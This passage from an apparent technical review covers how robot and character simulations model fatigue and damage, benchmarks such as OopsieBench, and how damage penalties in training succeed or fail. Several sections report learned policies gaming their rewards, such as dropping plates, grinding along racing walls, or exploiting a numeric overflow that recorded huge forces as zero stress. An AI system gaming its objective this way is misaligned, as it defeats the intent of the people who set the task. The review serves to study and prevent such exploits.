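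The numbers for the human character are also only loosely based on real people. The highest knee torque came from what the policy had used, not from measured human strength, so it ranged from 340 newton metres in the backflip to 810 in the kick. In training, F was 1 and R was 0.01, so the joints tired ten times as fast as the muscle in the example above and could sustain only about 1 per cent of their maximum torque. The researchers measured how far the tired movements departed from recordings of fresh ones. This confirms that fatigue changed the movements, but there were no recordings of tired people for comparison.

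### Fatigue in individual muscles

*MuscleVAE* (Feng, Xu and Liu, 2023) uses a more detailed anatomical model. Its character has 284 muscles, each with its own fatigue model, and the active share M_A serves as the muscle's activation. The policy chooses a target length for each muscle, and a spring-like controller calculates the force needed to reach it. The program then limits this force to what the muscle can produce at its current level of fatigue.

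In one test, the character held its arms out horizontally, and they gradually sank as the muscles tired. After a minute's rest, it could lift them to their original height. In another test, the character ran until it was tired and then walked or stood for a few seconds. Its muscles recovered faster when it stood, and it ran more normally afterwards. The team made fatigue build up 50 times faster in the running test so that the effect would show quickly.

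Unlike the cartwheeling character, this one didn't learn to rest by itself, so the researchers told it when to stop. When they didn't, it often continued until it lost its balance. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards copying the recording regardless of fatigue. They also report that the character sometimes tensed opposing muscles at the same time. They borrowed many of the muscle and fatigue values from studies of people with different bodies.

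### Testing the fatigue model on people

Researchers have checked the three-compartment model against a large body of data on static tasks, in which people push or hold without moving. The arm-holding test is a static task, although Feng and colleagues didn't compare its timing with real arms. Cartwheels and running involve movement, so the static data don't cover them.

In *A four-compartment controller model of muscle fatigue for static and dynamic tasks* (2025), Yang, Rakshit and colleagues tested the model on moving joints. They recruited 32 people and measured strength at the elbow, shoulder, hip and knee with a machine that controls how fast a joint can turn. Each session alternated static strength measurements with four one-minute bouts of movement at full effort.

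The participants lost strength after every bout. The model predicted a loss after the first bout but almost none after that, because its simulated muscles recovered a great deal during the rests in the strength measurements. It also predicts the same fatigue at any movement speed if the load is the same share of maximum strength, but the measurements showed that speed affects fatigue. Yang and colleagues propose splitting the fatigued compartment in two, one for fatigue in the nervous system and one for fatigue in the muscle, with the balance between them depending on speed. They fitted the new values to data from 14 of the participants and tested the result on the remaining data.

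Repeated cartwheels are much more like these bouts than like holding a weight still. If the three-compartment model also overestimates recovery for cartwheels, a real gymnast who tires at the same rate as the simulated one would need a longer rest and would have less strength left for each new attempt.

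## Counting damage in household manipulation

The simulations described so far put only the robot or the simulated body at risk, but a household robot can also break the things it handles. OopsieVerse, which Balaji and colleagues presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, covers both kinds of damage. It combines DamageSim, the add-on that estimates damage, with OopsieBench, a benchmark of household tasks. DamageSim works in the household simulators OmniGibson, which uses NVIDIA's Omniverse, and RoboCasa, which uses MuJoCo.

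### From contact force to lost health

DamageSim gives the robot and every object it tracks a health value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. If an object has several rigid parts, each part has its own health, and the object's health is the lowest of these values. At every simulation step, the program calculates mechanical, thermal and fluid damage and subtracts it from the health. Losing health doesn't weaken the object, so a plate at zero still behaves like an intact one.

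The mechanical formula starts from the contact forces on a part. DamageSim splits each force into a component along the part's acceleration and a component across it. It then adds up the sizes of these components over all contacts, which gives F∥ (along) and F⊥ (across). A blow that suddenly changes the part's motion contributes mostly to F∥, while squeezing or pressing against something fixed contributes mostly to F⊥. The damage in one step is

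ε = α F∥ + β F⊥

damage = Λ × max(ε − E, 0)

The weights α and β set how much each kind of load matters. E is a threshold in newtons, and Λ is the health lost for each newton above it. The table gives some of the values Balaji and colleagues used.

| Object | α | β | Threshold E (N) | Health lost per newton above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
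| Microwave | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |

Suppose a plate knocks against a counter, and for one step the forces on it total 54 newtons along its acceleration and 8 across it. The load ε is 54 + 0.5 × 8 = 58 newtons, which is 8 above the threshold, so the plate loses 80 points and has 20 left. A knock half as hard would do no damage, even if repeated indefinitely. A robot that presses its hand against the counter with 100 newtons loses 6 points per step and reaches zero after 17 steps. But a blow of 1,000 newtons along the hand's acceleration adds only 10 newtons to the load, so these settings leave out almost all of the kind of impact that breaks gears in legged robots.

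The split by direction can also give odd results. If two fingers squeeze a wineglass from opposite sides with 10 newtons each, the sizes add up to 20 newtons. When the glass accelerates upwards, perpendicular to the squeeze, this counts as 10 newtons and does no harm. When it accelerates sideways, in line with the fingers, the same squeeze counts as 20 newtons and destroys the glass in one step. The formula also doesn't include step length, so halving the simulator's step doubles the damage a steady push does per second.

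Thermal damage is proportional to the number of degrees by which an object is above its upper temperature limit or below its lower one. Fluid damage has the same form as mechanical damage, with the number of simulated liquid particles touching a part in place of the load:

thermal damage = Λ × max(T − T_hot, 0) + Λ × max(T_cold − T, 0)

fluid damage = Λ × max(c − C, 0)

The robot's upper limit is 40 °C and its Λ is 1, so at 60 °C it loses 20 points per step. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each extra one, so 30 particles would destroy it in two steps. Both formulas work only in OmniGibson, which tracks temperatures and liquids. The thermal formula is meant for hazards such as flames and hot surfaces, not for heat from the robot's own motors.

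### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

OopsieBench has 32 tasks, 17 in OmniGibson and 15 in RoboCasa, based on 21 designs. The robot might have to lift an egg, put a cereal box on a shelf among glass bottles, pour water near a laptop or add a log to a lit fire. Most tasks have a quick solution that risks damage and a more careful one that avoids it. The published task list, RobIn Lab's *OopsieBench*, has only 29 tasks.

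Balaji and colleagues used the benchmark to test GR00T, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They did not train the model further for these tasks. A trial counted as safe only if the robot completed the task and DamageSim registered no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
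| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

The team reports 30 trials per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 trials better. Assuming 25 trials, GR00T opened the microwave door 23 times, but only once safely. The safety rule is strict: a robot that pushes with 71 newtons for a single step loses a fifth of a point, and the trial is disqualified. However, average health in the microwave-door trials was only 34 out of 100, so most of the damage came from much more than slight violations.

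A second benchmark, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap with different rules. It left existing tasks unchanged and checked recordings of each trial against up to eight rules, including a 200-newton limit on contact force and a ban on moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm. In a set of RoboCasa kitchen tasks, each policy broke at least one rule in 38 to 56 per cent of its successful trials. More capable policies were not safer overall. The best of the nine policies completed 82 per cent of its trials and followed the rules in 50 per cent, while another completed 43 per cent and followed them in 52 per cent.

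Fan and colleagues also found tasks on which every policy did badly. Even the policy with the lowest violation rate broke a rule in 57 per cent of its successful attempts to turn on a microwave. GR00T's low score on its own version of that task may therefore be due as much to the task, or to where the threshold was set, as to the policy.

### Learning from safer demonstrations

Many household policies learn by imitation, with a network learning to copy people who steer the robot through a task. Balaji and colleagues collected demonstrations of five tasks in simulation. In half of the demonstrations, the person steering saw a live health bar for each object. The paper's table of demonstrations per task adds up to 360, but the paper elsewhere gives totals of 90 and 450.

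The team then trained policies on five selections of this data:

- all the demonstrations
- only those made with health bars
- only those made without health bars
- all except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all except the individual moments that led to damage within the next eight steps

Each policy had 30 trials per task, and a trial counted as safe if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95. The policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the counter every time, but safely in only about 35 per cent of trials. Across the five tasks, policies trained on the three selections that used damage information completed substantially more trials safely, with little loss in overall completion. In the shelf task, a policy trained without health bars often pushed the cereal box towards fragile objects. When damaging demonstrations were filtered out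 of the training data, the policy more often moved the box towards the side with no fragile objects.

Most of this damage was a side effect of the policies copying people who couldn't see what they were damaging. Gentler policies finished the tasks almost as often.

Safety labels can also improve a policy that has already finished training. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successful attempts that started from the same position, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one in each pair. The share of trials that followed all the rules rose from 85 to 91 per cent, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell by less than one percentage point.

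### Damage as a penalty in the reward

In a further set of experiments, Balaji and colleagues used reinforcement learning and subtracted the damage from the reward:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

The weight w sets how much damage matters. The table compares safe completion with and without this penalty.

| Task | Starting point | Without penalty | With penalty |
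|---|---|---|---|
| Place a plate | Untrained policy | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
| Move a glass of water | Policy trained on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Shelve a cereal box | Policy trained on demonstrations made without health bars | 13% | 33% |

In the plate task, the policy trained with the task reward alone learned a clear exploit, which was to drop the plate. The robot starts with the plate above the counter, loses reward at each step in proportion to the plate's distance from its target, and earns a large bonus when the plate arrives.

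The training algorithm further favours dropping the plate because it discounts rewards by 1 per cent for every step of delay. If the bonus is 300 units, as it was in the water task, it is worth about 285 units at the start of the episode when the plate falls in 5 steps, and about 182 when the robot takes 50 steps to lower it gently. Dropping a plate that can't break therefore gains about 100 units, before counting the smaller distance penalty. The damage penalty made gentle placement the better choice.

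In the water task, the original policy already completed every trial, so it did not need the unsafe movements to finish. An episode ended with a large penalty if any object's health reached zero. After training with this rule, every completion was safe.

The shelf policy improved least. It produces each movement by refining random starting numbers into a sequence of actions. The team left this policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose better starting numbers. This method can only select movements the original policy can produce, which may explain why two-thirds of trials still failed to meet the safety standard.

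Only the plate experiment included a matching policy trained from scratch on the task reward alone. The other two experiments compared a policy before and after further training, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training rather than the damage penalty. The team gives no trial counts for these three results.

### A test on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues also ran two imitation policies on a real Franka Panda arm. The tasks were putting a cereal box on a shelf and pouring water into a cup near a laptop, and each policy had 10 trials per task. One policy had learned from demonstrations made without health bars, and the other from the set that excluded damaging episodes. The table combines the results from both tasks.

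| Result | Without health bars | Damaging episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Completed safely | 1 of 20 (5%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Unsafe behaviour | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

This is a drop of 60 percentage points, or four-fifths of the unsafe trials, though the team calls it a 60 per cent reduction in unsafe behaviour. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 trials per policy. It is less clear what data the baseline was trained on, because the project page by Balaji and colleagues describes it as trained on all the data.

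Real objects have no health value to read, so the researchers judged safety by visible signs, such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop. The test is good evidence that filtering demonstrations in simulation can make a real robot more careful. It doesn't test the force thresholds, because a policy can avoid knocking over a bottle whether the bottle would break at 15 newtons or 150.

### Thresholds and measured breakage

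Balaji and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and describe their formulas as approximations. They didn't break any real objects to check them. Some of the values look arbitrary. A beer bottle has the same 15-newton threshold as a wineglass, while a wine bottle has a threshold of 50 newtons. Users can edit all these values, and the team suggests that language models could help choose them.

Errors in the simulated forces matter most for fragile objects. A wineglass loses all its health if the load exceeds the threshold by 1 newton for a single step. Fan and colleagues warn that the height of a brief force peak in MuJoCo partly depends on how the engine calculates contact. In their tabletop tests, the typical violation of a force limit lasted one control step, so a false spike could easily cause a glass to be counted as broken.

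Engineers can instead calculate a damage threshold from the material's properties. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) records how a simulated gripper holds an object, then uses a separate, more detailed program to find the smallest force that would damage the object in that grip. For eggs, it takes the shell's stiffness and strength from published tests. Without further adjustment, the model predicted the breaking loads of half-eggshells with errors of 8 to 21 per cent relative to measured values.

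The threshold still depends on what counts as damage. Those half-shells broke at about 35 to 50 newtons, but the benchmark rejects an egg at the first small crack, because a cracked egg can't be sold as graded. In a typical grip, that crack is calculated to appear at about 5 newtons per finger.

Park and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models on a simulated arm, with 12 trials per model and object. On the six more delicate objects, the models completed the task in 48.3 per cent of trials, but did so without damage in only 13.5 per cent. They succeeded in 45 per cent of trials with the egg but kept the shell intact in only one of 120. The models tended to close the gripper fully whatever they were holding, probably because training data often record a gripper only as open or closed.

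The researchers retrained one model using labels that gave a suitable grip for each kind of object. Safe completion rose from 13.9 to 25.0 per cent, but overall completion fell from 70.8 to 38.9 per cent. The retrained model also differed in its training data and method, so the new labels may not explain the whole change. The benchmark covers damage from squeezing but not from drops or knocks, and the researchers have not yet checked its predictions with a physical robot.

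### Simulators in which objects deform or break

Some newer simulators calculate how an object changes shape, which allows a more direct measure of damage than contact force. *SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides soft objects such as bakery items into small elements and limits how far each object may deform. On one group of tasks, a policy that used cameras placed the object correctly in 70.4 per cent of trials, but only 21.4 per cent were safe. A policy that used touch sensors in the gripper's fingers had a similar success rate and was safe in 35.6 per cent. It could also set how far the gripper closed, while the camera policy could only open or close it, so the improvement may not be due to touch alone.

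Training can use the calculated stress directly. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation* (Ikemura, Dong and colleagues, 2025) penalised the stress inside fragile objects. The resulting policies completed the tasks while putting 36.5 per cent less stress on the objects than policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also picked up and pushed real tofu without further training.

*SceneAgent* (2026) describes simulated parchment that tears along a path that depends on the forces on it, and simulated ceramic jars made of patches joined by bonds. The bonds break permanently when the stress in the jar wall exceeds the material's strength. The parchment's strength values are engineering estimates that the developers have not yet compared with measured breaking forces.

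Outside household robotics, the driving simulator BeamNG has a damage sensor that reports a vehicle's overall damage and the damage to individual parts. Developers can use these values to score driver-assistance systems.

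## How a damage cost can fail

In OopsieVerse, subtracting damage from the reward was enough to stop a policy from dropping plates. But the same method can leave a policy as destructive as before, or train a robot not to move. The result depends on the form and size of the damage cost (also called a damage penalty). It also depends on the damage estimate, because a policy may learn to lower the estimate without lowering the damage.

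### Different rules for the same gear

The imaginary one-gear robot earns 0.1 units per step for each newton metre of torque, up to its cap of 20. The table gives the torque that earns the highest net reward under each of several rules.

| Rule | Best torque (Nm) | Gear life (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage cost | 20 | 1,950 |
| Repair cost of 100,000 units, in proportion to wear | 10.1 | 890,000 |
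| 0.09 units for each newton metre above 10 | 20 | 1,950 |
| 0.11 units for each newton metre above 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 units times the square of the excess above 10 | 11 | 424,000 |
| A broken gear ends the ten-second episode | 19.9 | 2,000 |
| Average wear of at most one gear per million steps | 10 | 1,000,000 |

The repair cost discourages wear at every torque but does not forbid any torque. If speed earned more, the robot would use torques that cause more wear.

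A penalty that applies only above a threshold, here 10 newton metres, has no effect below it, so training raises the torque at least that far. Each extra newton metre earns 0.1 units of reward, so a penalty of 0.09 units per newton metre is too small to stop the torque from rising further. At 0.11 units, the torque stops exactly at the threshold. A squared penalty is almost flat just above the threshold, so the best torque is always slightly higher than 10 newton metres. An engineer who needs the torque to stay below 10 would have to set the threshold lower.

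Ending the episode when the gear breaks has almost no effect, because every episode starts with a new gear and lasts only 2,000 steps. The rule works much better against sudden damage, such as damage from a fall.

### Ending the episode

The threat of losing all later reward weakens during an episode and disappears at the end, when there is no later reward to lose. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to reach a target within six seconds. The main reward depended only on how close the robot was to the target at the end. If the simulator measures this distance over too short a period, the policy learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. A real robot would then crash, but the simulator resets before that happens. Rudin and colleagues measured the distance over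 the whole final second, so the robot had to stop at the target and stay upright.

Discounting also makes ending an episode a weaker deterrent. At a discount of 1 per cent per step, all future reward is worth at most about 100 steps of reward. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used this discount for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot whose policy acts 50 times a second. Ending an episode therefore takes away at most about two seconds' worth of reward, however long the real repair would take.

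A large damage cost can turn a positive reward negative, which makes ending the episode early attractive. A robot that loses 1 unit per step loses less by falling after 10 steps than by staying up for 200. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the problem of early termination with a pendulum that should balance upright. If training minimises costs and a large tilt ends the episode, it can get stuck on a solution that tips the pendulum over to stop the costs. The usual remedies are a bonus for every step survived or a penalty for ending early. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) uses a penalty of 200 units for a robot whose reward is otherwise always negative.

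Another way to avoid this is to stop the reward from falling below zero, as *Shape Your Body* (2026) does for most of its reward terms. But once the penalties have cancelled the reward for a step, further damage in that step doesn't lower it. With this floor, the gear robot's reward would be zero at every torque from 13.3 to 20 newton metres, so a policy that started in that range would have no incentive to slow down.

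Strict rules can also prevent learning. Chane-Sane and colleagues gave Solo-12 more than 60 limits, on quantities such as joint torque, joint speed and foot force. When any violation cut off all later reward, the policies learned nothing and scored zero, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. The team's own method reduces the reward gradually. A violation multiplies the reward for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, where

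δ = p_max × (size of violation) / (largest recent violation)

If the robot breaks several limits at once, the highest δ applies. During training, p_max rises from 0.05 to 0.25 for most limits but stays at 1 for foot force and for knee or body collisions.

Suppose that late in training the largest recent torque violation is 2 newton metres. A violation of 0.5 newton metres then gives a δ of about 0.06. When the largest recent violation falls to 1 newton metre, the same 0.5 newton metre violation gives about 0.13, so the rule becomes stricter as the policy improves. In simulation on flat ground, Solo-12 exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an existing method of constrained training. It also earned 15 per cent more reward.

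A damage cost can make a policy too cautious. The real Solo-12 often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts. Chane-Sane and colleagues then turned the speed command into another limit, so that standing still also counted as a violation. Success rose to 85 per cent, but the share of time spent above the torque limit on those stairs rose from 0.3 to 1.8 per cent. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes similar behaviour on stepping stones and balance beams, where a policy trained from scratch tends to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Its remedy is a bonus for keeping the forward speed close to the command.

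The survival rule that Milosevic and colleagues used for simulated walkers has a weakness when overloads are large. An overload of 10 on their scale leaves 14 per cent of the remaining reward, and an overload of 20 leaves 2 per cent. A policy that has already lost almost all its reward therefore gains little reward by preventing further damage. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the probability of survival can stay the same while the total damage grows without limit, and they warn that the rule discourages harmful actions but doesn't forbid them.

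### Budgets and weakened bodies

A constraint sets a limit, and the training algorithm determines how heavily to penalise damage. In the standard form, the average total cost per episode must stay within a budget. The algorithm typically raises the penalty while the average is over budget and lowers it when under. With neural networks, this adjustment doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the budget.

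An engineer can often choose a budget more easily than a weight. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) sets a limit of 0.1 metres per second on contact velocity, which has a plain physical meaning. Well-chosen reward weights could produce similar controllers, but finding them takes trial and error. In the gear example, a life of a million steps corresponds to a repair cost of about 111,000 units, which would be hard to guess.

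*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a budget limits the reward a policy can achieve, the best policy uses the whole budget. Any safety margin must therefore be built into the budget.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within the budget, but in one episode in ten the cost is four times the budget. An average is a sensible measure of gear wear, which builds up in the same gear over all the episodes, but a poor measure of fracture, because one hard landing can break a leg however soft the others are.

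*LoComposition* (2026) uses two kinds of cost for a four-legged robot. It keeps the robot within its operating range through limits enforced by cutting off later reward, and it uses an energy term in the reward to select an efficient gait within that range. The same division would suit damage, with strict limits for loads that break a part at once and a running cost for slow wear.

Damage can instead weaken the simulated body, as fatigue did for the cartwheeling character. This needs no weight, because the lost ability itself makes the policy perform worse. However, training favours protecting a part only if the task requires that part before the next reset. Suppose the gear robot's torque cap falls in proportion to the gear's remaining life. If the robot uses all the torque available for ten seconds, it averages almost 17 newton metres and wears away 24 per cent of the gear. Using less torque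 at first would raise the average by only about 1 per cent. A part that the task doesn't require, such as an idle hand, would get no protection.

### Walls in Gran Turismo

Racing games show how the form and size of a cost interact. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021) trained policies to drive in a realistic PlayStation racing simulator. When the only reward was the distance gained along the centre of the track, the policies ground along the walls instead of braking for sharp curves.

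Fuchs and colleagues attribute the lack of braking to discounting. Hitting a wall slows the car, but the lost time comes later and counts for less than the speed the car keeps by not braking. If that is the whole explanation, grinding along the wall may have made laps slower, and the damage would be a side effect of short-sighted training. Grinding was an exploit if it made laps faster. Comparing lap times with and without a wall penalty would show which happened.

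The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for touching the wall. Depending on its size, the car either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. They then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed:

reward = progress − c v² while the car touches a wall

With this penalty, the policy learned to brake and drive properly. On one track, its best lap beat the fastest of more than 52,000 human players by 0.15 seconds.

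A car scraping along 50 metres of wall touches it for 1.25 seconds at 40 metres per second and for 5 seconds at 10. If the fixed penalty applies at every step of contact, the slower car's total penalty is four times as large, whereas the squared-speed penalty gives the faster car four times the total. Braking also lowers the squared-speed penalty even if the car still hits the wall, so a policy can improve gradually. A fixed penalty falls only if the car shortens or avoids contact, and early in training the surest way to avoid contact is to stay still.

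More recent racing agents still need hand-written collision penalties. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) penalise the time spent touching a barrier multiplied by the car's speed, to stop the agent from using barriers to change direction quickly. This product is the distance scraped. The penalty has a weight of 20 and progress a weight of 1, so if both distances are in metres, each metre scraped cancels 20 metres of progress.

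For contact with other cars, Lee and colleagues combine a fixed penalty of 6 with half the square of the speed difference. The fixed part is larger when the speeds differ by less than about 3.5 metres per second, so it discourages gentle pushing, which the squared part would barely penalize. In a crash at a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the squared part is 50.

*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) trains small self-driving race cars with a fixed penalty of 25 units for a collision, which ends the episode. The car also loses reward for coming within half a metre of a wall or a competitor. This proximity penalty led the car to take evasive action sooner and reduced crashes.

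In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 200 reward functions, all of which included a term for collisions. They also took two rewards that had produced poor drivers and adjusted their weights until both scored recorded driving almost exactly as a good reward did. After retraining, one of the two drivers finished in better positions but collided more. Two rewards can therefore give nearly the same scores to old recordings and still lead to different amounts of damage, perhaps because the new policy gets into situations that the recordings don't contain.

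The right weight also depends partly on preference. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learns the weights for collisions and overtaking to control how aggressively or timidly the car drives.

### A repair cost that is wrong by a factor of ten

The gear example shows how much a wrong weight matters when the damage formula is correct. The true repair cost is 100,000 units, and the last column subtracts this cost regardless of the one used in training.

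| Repair cost in training | Best torque (Nm) | Gear life (steps) | Distance on one gear | True net reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.5 | 67,000 | 450 m | −0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10.1 | 890,000 | 4.5 km | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6 | 11,800,000 | 45 km | 0.75 |

Each tenfold change in the damage cost changes the torque by only about a third but the gear's life about thirteenfold. An engineer watching the robot would see a modest difference in speed and might not suspect that the gear would fail after 5.5 minutes instead of 74.

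When the cost of a repair is uncertain, a high estimate is safer than a low one. Setting the damage cost ten times too high loses 17 per cent of the true net reward, while setting it ten times too low makes the robot cost more in gears than it earns.

A high estimate of the gear's cost is safe here because wear almost disappears at low torque, so the robot can still move. The fixed wall penalty in Gran Turismo did not shrink for lighter contact, and the car stopped. The straight-line penalty above 10 newton metres is just as abrupt, since it has no effect on the policy at 0.09 units and full effect at 0.11. A penalty that rises steeply with load, as real wear does, works despite a much larger error in its weight. But a penalty of any shape fails if its weight is too small, as the mis-set ligament penalty in the Learning to Run challenge showed.

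Changing the task can make the damage penalty's weight less important. Rudin and colleagues gave the ANYmal robot no extra reward for reaching its target early. As long as it arrived in time, it could walk gently and reduce its penalties for torque, collisions and foot acceleration without losing any of the main reward. Most of the avoidable damage then no longer helps the robot earn the main reward, so even a small penalty can remove it.

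### Forces too large to record

Training can also exploit errors in the damage estimate. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets the braking pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

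Feldt expected a long search, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These controllers produced forces too large for the program to store. The stored number sometimes rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading, and the program recorded a landing with no stress.

Unlike most simulators that training exploits, Feldt's did include the relevant damage measure. The measure failed only at forces no sensible engineer would have chosen, but an evolutionary search isn't limited to sensible choices. Capping the value at its maximum instead of letting it roll over would have closed this loophole. The search succeeded so quickly that Feldt suspected an error and, after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, began to suspect the physics.

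### Cooling from the commanded speed

Ségas and colleagues closed a possible loophole before training. In their thermal model of the Go2, a front calf motor loses 50 per cent more heat to the air when the robot moves at 1 metre per second than when it stands still, and almost 80 per cent more at 2 metres per second.

If the formula used the robot's measured speed, a policy commanded to walk at 1 metre per second could lower its thermal penalty by going faster. It might also lower the penalty by rocking the robot's body back and forth, which would register as speed without producing the same airflow. Ségas and colleagues therefore used the commanded speed, which the policy can't change, "to prevent reward hacking".

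This guard introduces a small error, because a robot stuck on a stair with a command of 1 metre per second gets credit for airflow that isn't there. The reward for following the command should discourage the policy from learning to get stuck to gain this credit.

### Whether a better model leaves less to exploit

One objection to all damage costs is that each new term is another number a policy can learn to exploit. Feldt's stress measure and the fatigue reward that led a simulated character to jump higher both support this objection. One correction can also create the need for another. Walking incurred larger penalties than standing, and discounting made later penalties count for less, so Rudin and colleagues' policy learned to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment. They added a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.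 In principle, a policy could avoid that penalty by moving at 0.11 metres per second.

A measured physical model arguably leaves a policy less room for exploits than a hand-tuned penalty does. A penalty on squared torque omits the heat from friction in fast-moving joints, so a policy can reduce the penalty by replacing torque with speed. The thermal model of Ségas and colleagues includes heat from both torque and friction. It also replaced three reward terms, which left the policy fewer terms to exploit.

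A physical model still depends on the measurements used to fit it. When Ségas and colleagues fitted their model to temperatures alone, it underestimated friction by half and the heat loss from the body to the air by 72 per cent. It still reproduced the recorded temperatures fairly well, because the errors partly cancelled in the recorded gaits. A policy trained against that version could have found a gait where they didn't cancel, for example by moving its joints faster. Measuring the electrical power as well left much less room for such errors.

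A damage cost can also fail after experts have approved it. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that used a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The search put them all at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, and the next result broke another physical law. The model had presumably worked for the arrangements that physicists normally study, but nothing restricted the search to those arrangements.

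The best defence is therefore to test the model on the behaviour that training produces. Ségas and colleagues included gaits from their own thermal policy in the recordings they used to check the model, and its predictions remained accurate. Most hand-tuned penalties can't be tested this way, because they don't predict anything an engineer can measure. This evidence supports using the measured model over a hand-tuned penalty, as long as the policy stays within the speeds, loads and gaits that the measurements cover.

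Even an accurate damage model can give wrong results if the simulator gives it the wrong loads. The 4.6 °C gap between the real and simulated Go2 came from the simulated movement, not from the thermal model. Gear wear is far more sensitive to load errors than temperature is. If the real torque is 10 per cent higher than the simulated torque, the hypothetical gear wears out 2.4 times as fast as the simulation predicts.

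## Methods that do without a damage model

A damage model needs measured limits for each part and accurate simulated loads, and many teams have neither. To stop a policy from depending on a simulator's mistakes, some teams instead vary the simulator at random or test a few policies on the real robot during the search. Others let the robot learn without a simulator, or build it strongly enough to survive whatever the policy does. Researchers developed the first two methods to handle inaccurate physics, and it isn't obvious that these methods help with heat, wear or fracture.

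### Hiding bad physics in noise

Evolving a controller directly on a robot is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment where a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving, and adds that machines break down under such continuous battering. A simulator avoids both problems, but evolution can exploit any inaccuracy in the simulator.

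Jakobi's method keeps controllers from relying on the inaccurate parts of a simulator. The designer first identifies the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task needs, called the base set, and models them roughly. The simulator also needs many details that have no counterpart in reality, which Jakobi calls implementation aspects. The method varies these details at random from trial to trial, so much that no controller relying on them can score well every time. It also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the designer's likely error, so a successful controller has to tolerate errors of that size.

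The changes have to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise to every trial. Controllers evolved to use the noise and failed on the real robot.

To test the method, Jakobi evolved a controller for the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, to solve a T-shaped maze. The robot passes a light on its left or right on the way to the junction, and must then turn to that side. The junction was awkward to simulate, so Jakobi left it out. The simulated robot drove down a straight corridor until the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor. This left an unbroken wall behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening. The simulator gave the sensors facing that part of the wall high readings in some trials and low or random ones in others, so a reliable controller had to ignore them.

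The evolutionary run took about four hours on a workstation, and Jakobi calculated that the same run would have taken more than 17 months on the robot. The finished controller solved a real maze in all 60 trials, 20 of them in corridors narrower than any in the simulator. In a second experiment, a robot with a camera learned to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle.

*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) applied the method to a walking robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. A full simulation would have had to compute what happens when legs collide or the belly drags along the ground, but Jakobi modelled only good walking. In the simulator, a leg moving the wrong way slowed the robot less if it was raised higher, so the fastest gaits lifted those legs well off the ground. The simulator was badly wrong about gaits in which the legs collided, but a controller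 that walked well never used them. Jakobi reported that the evolved behaviour transferred perfectly to the real robot.

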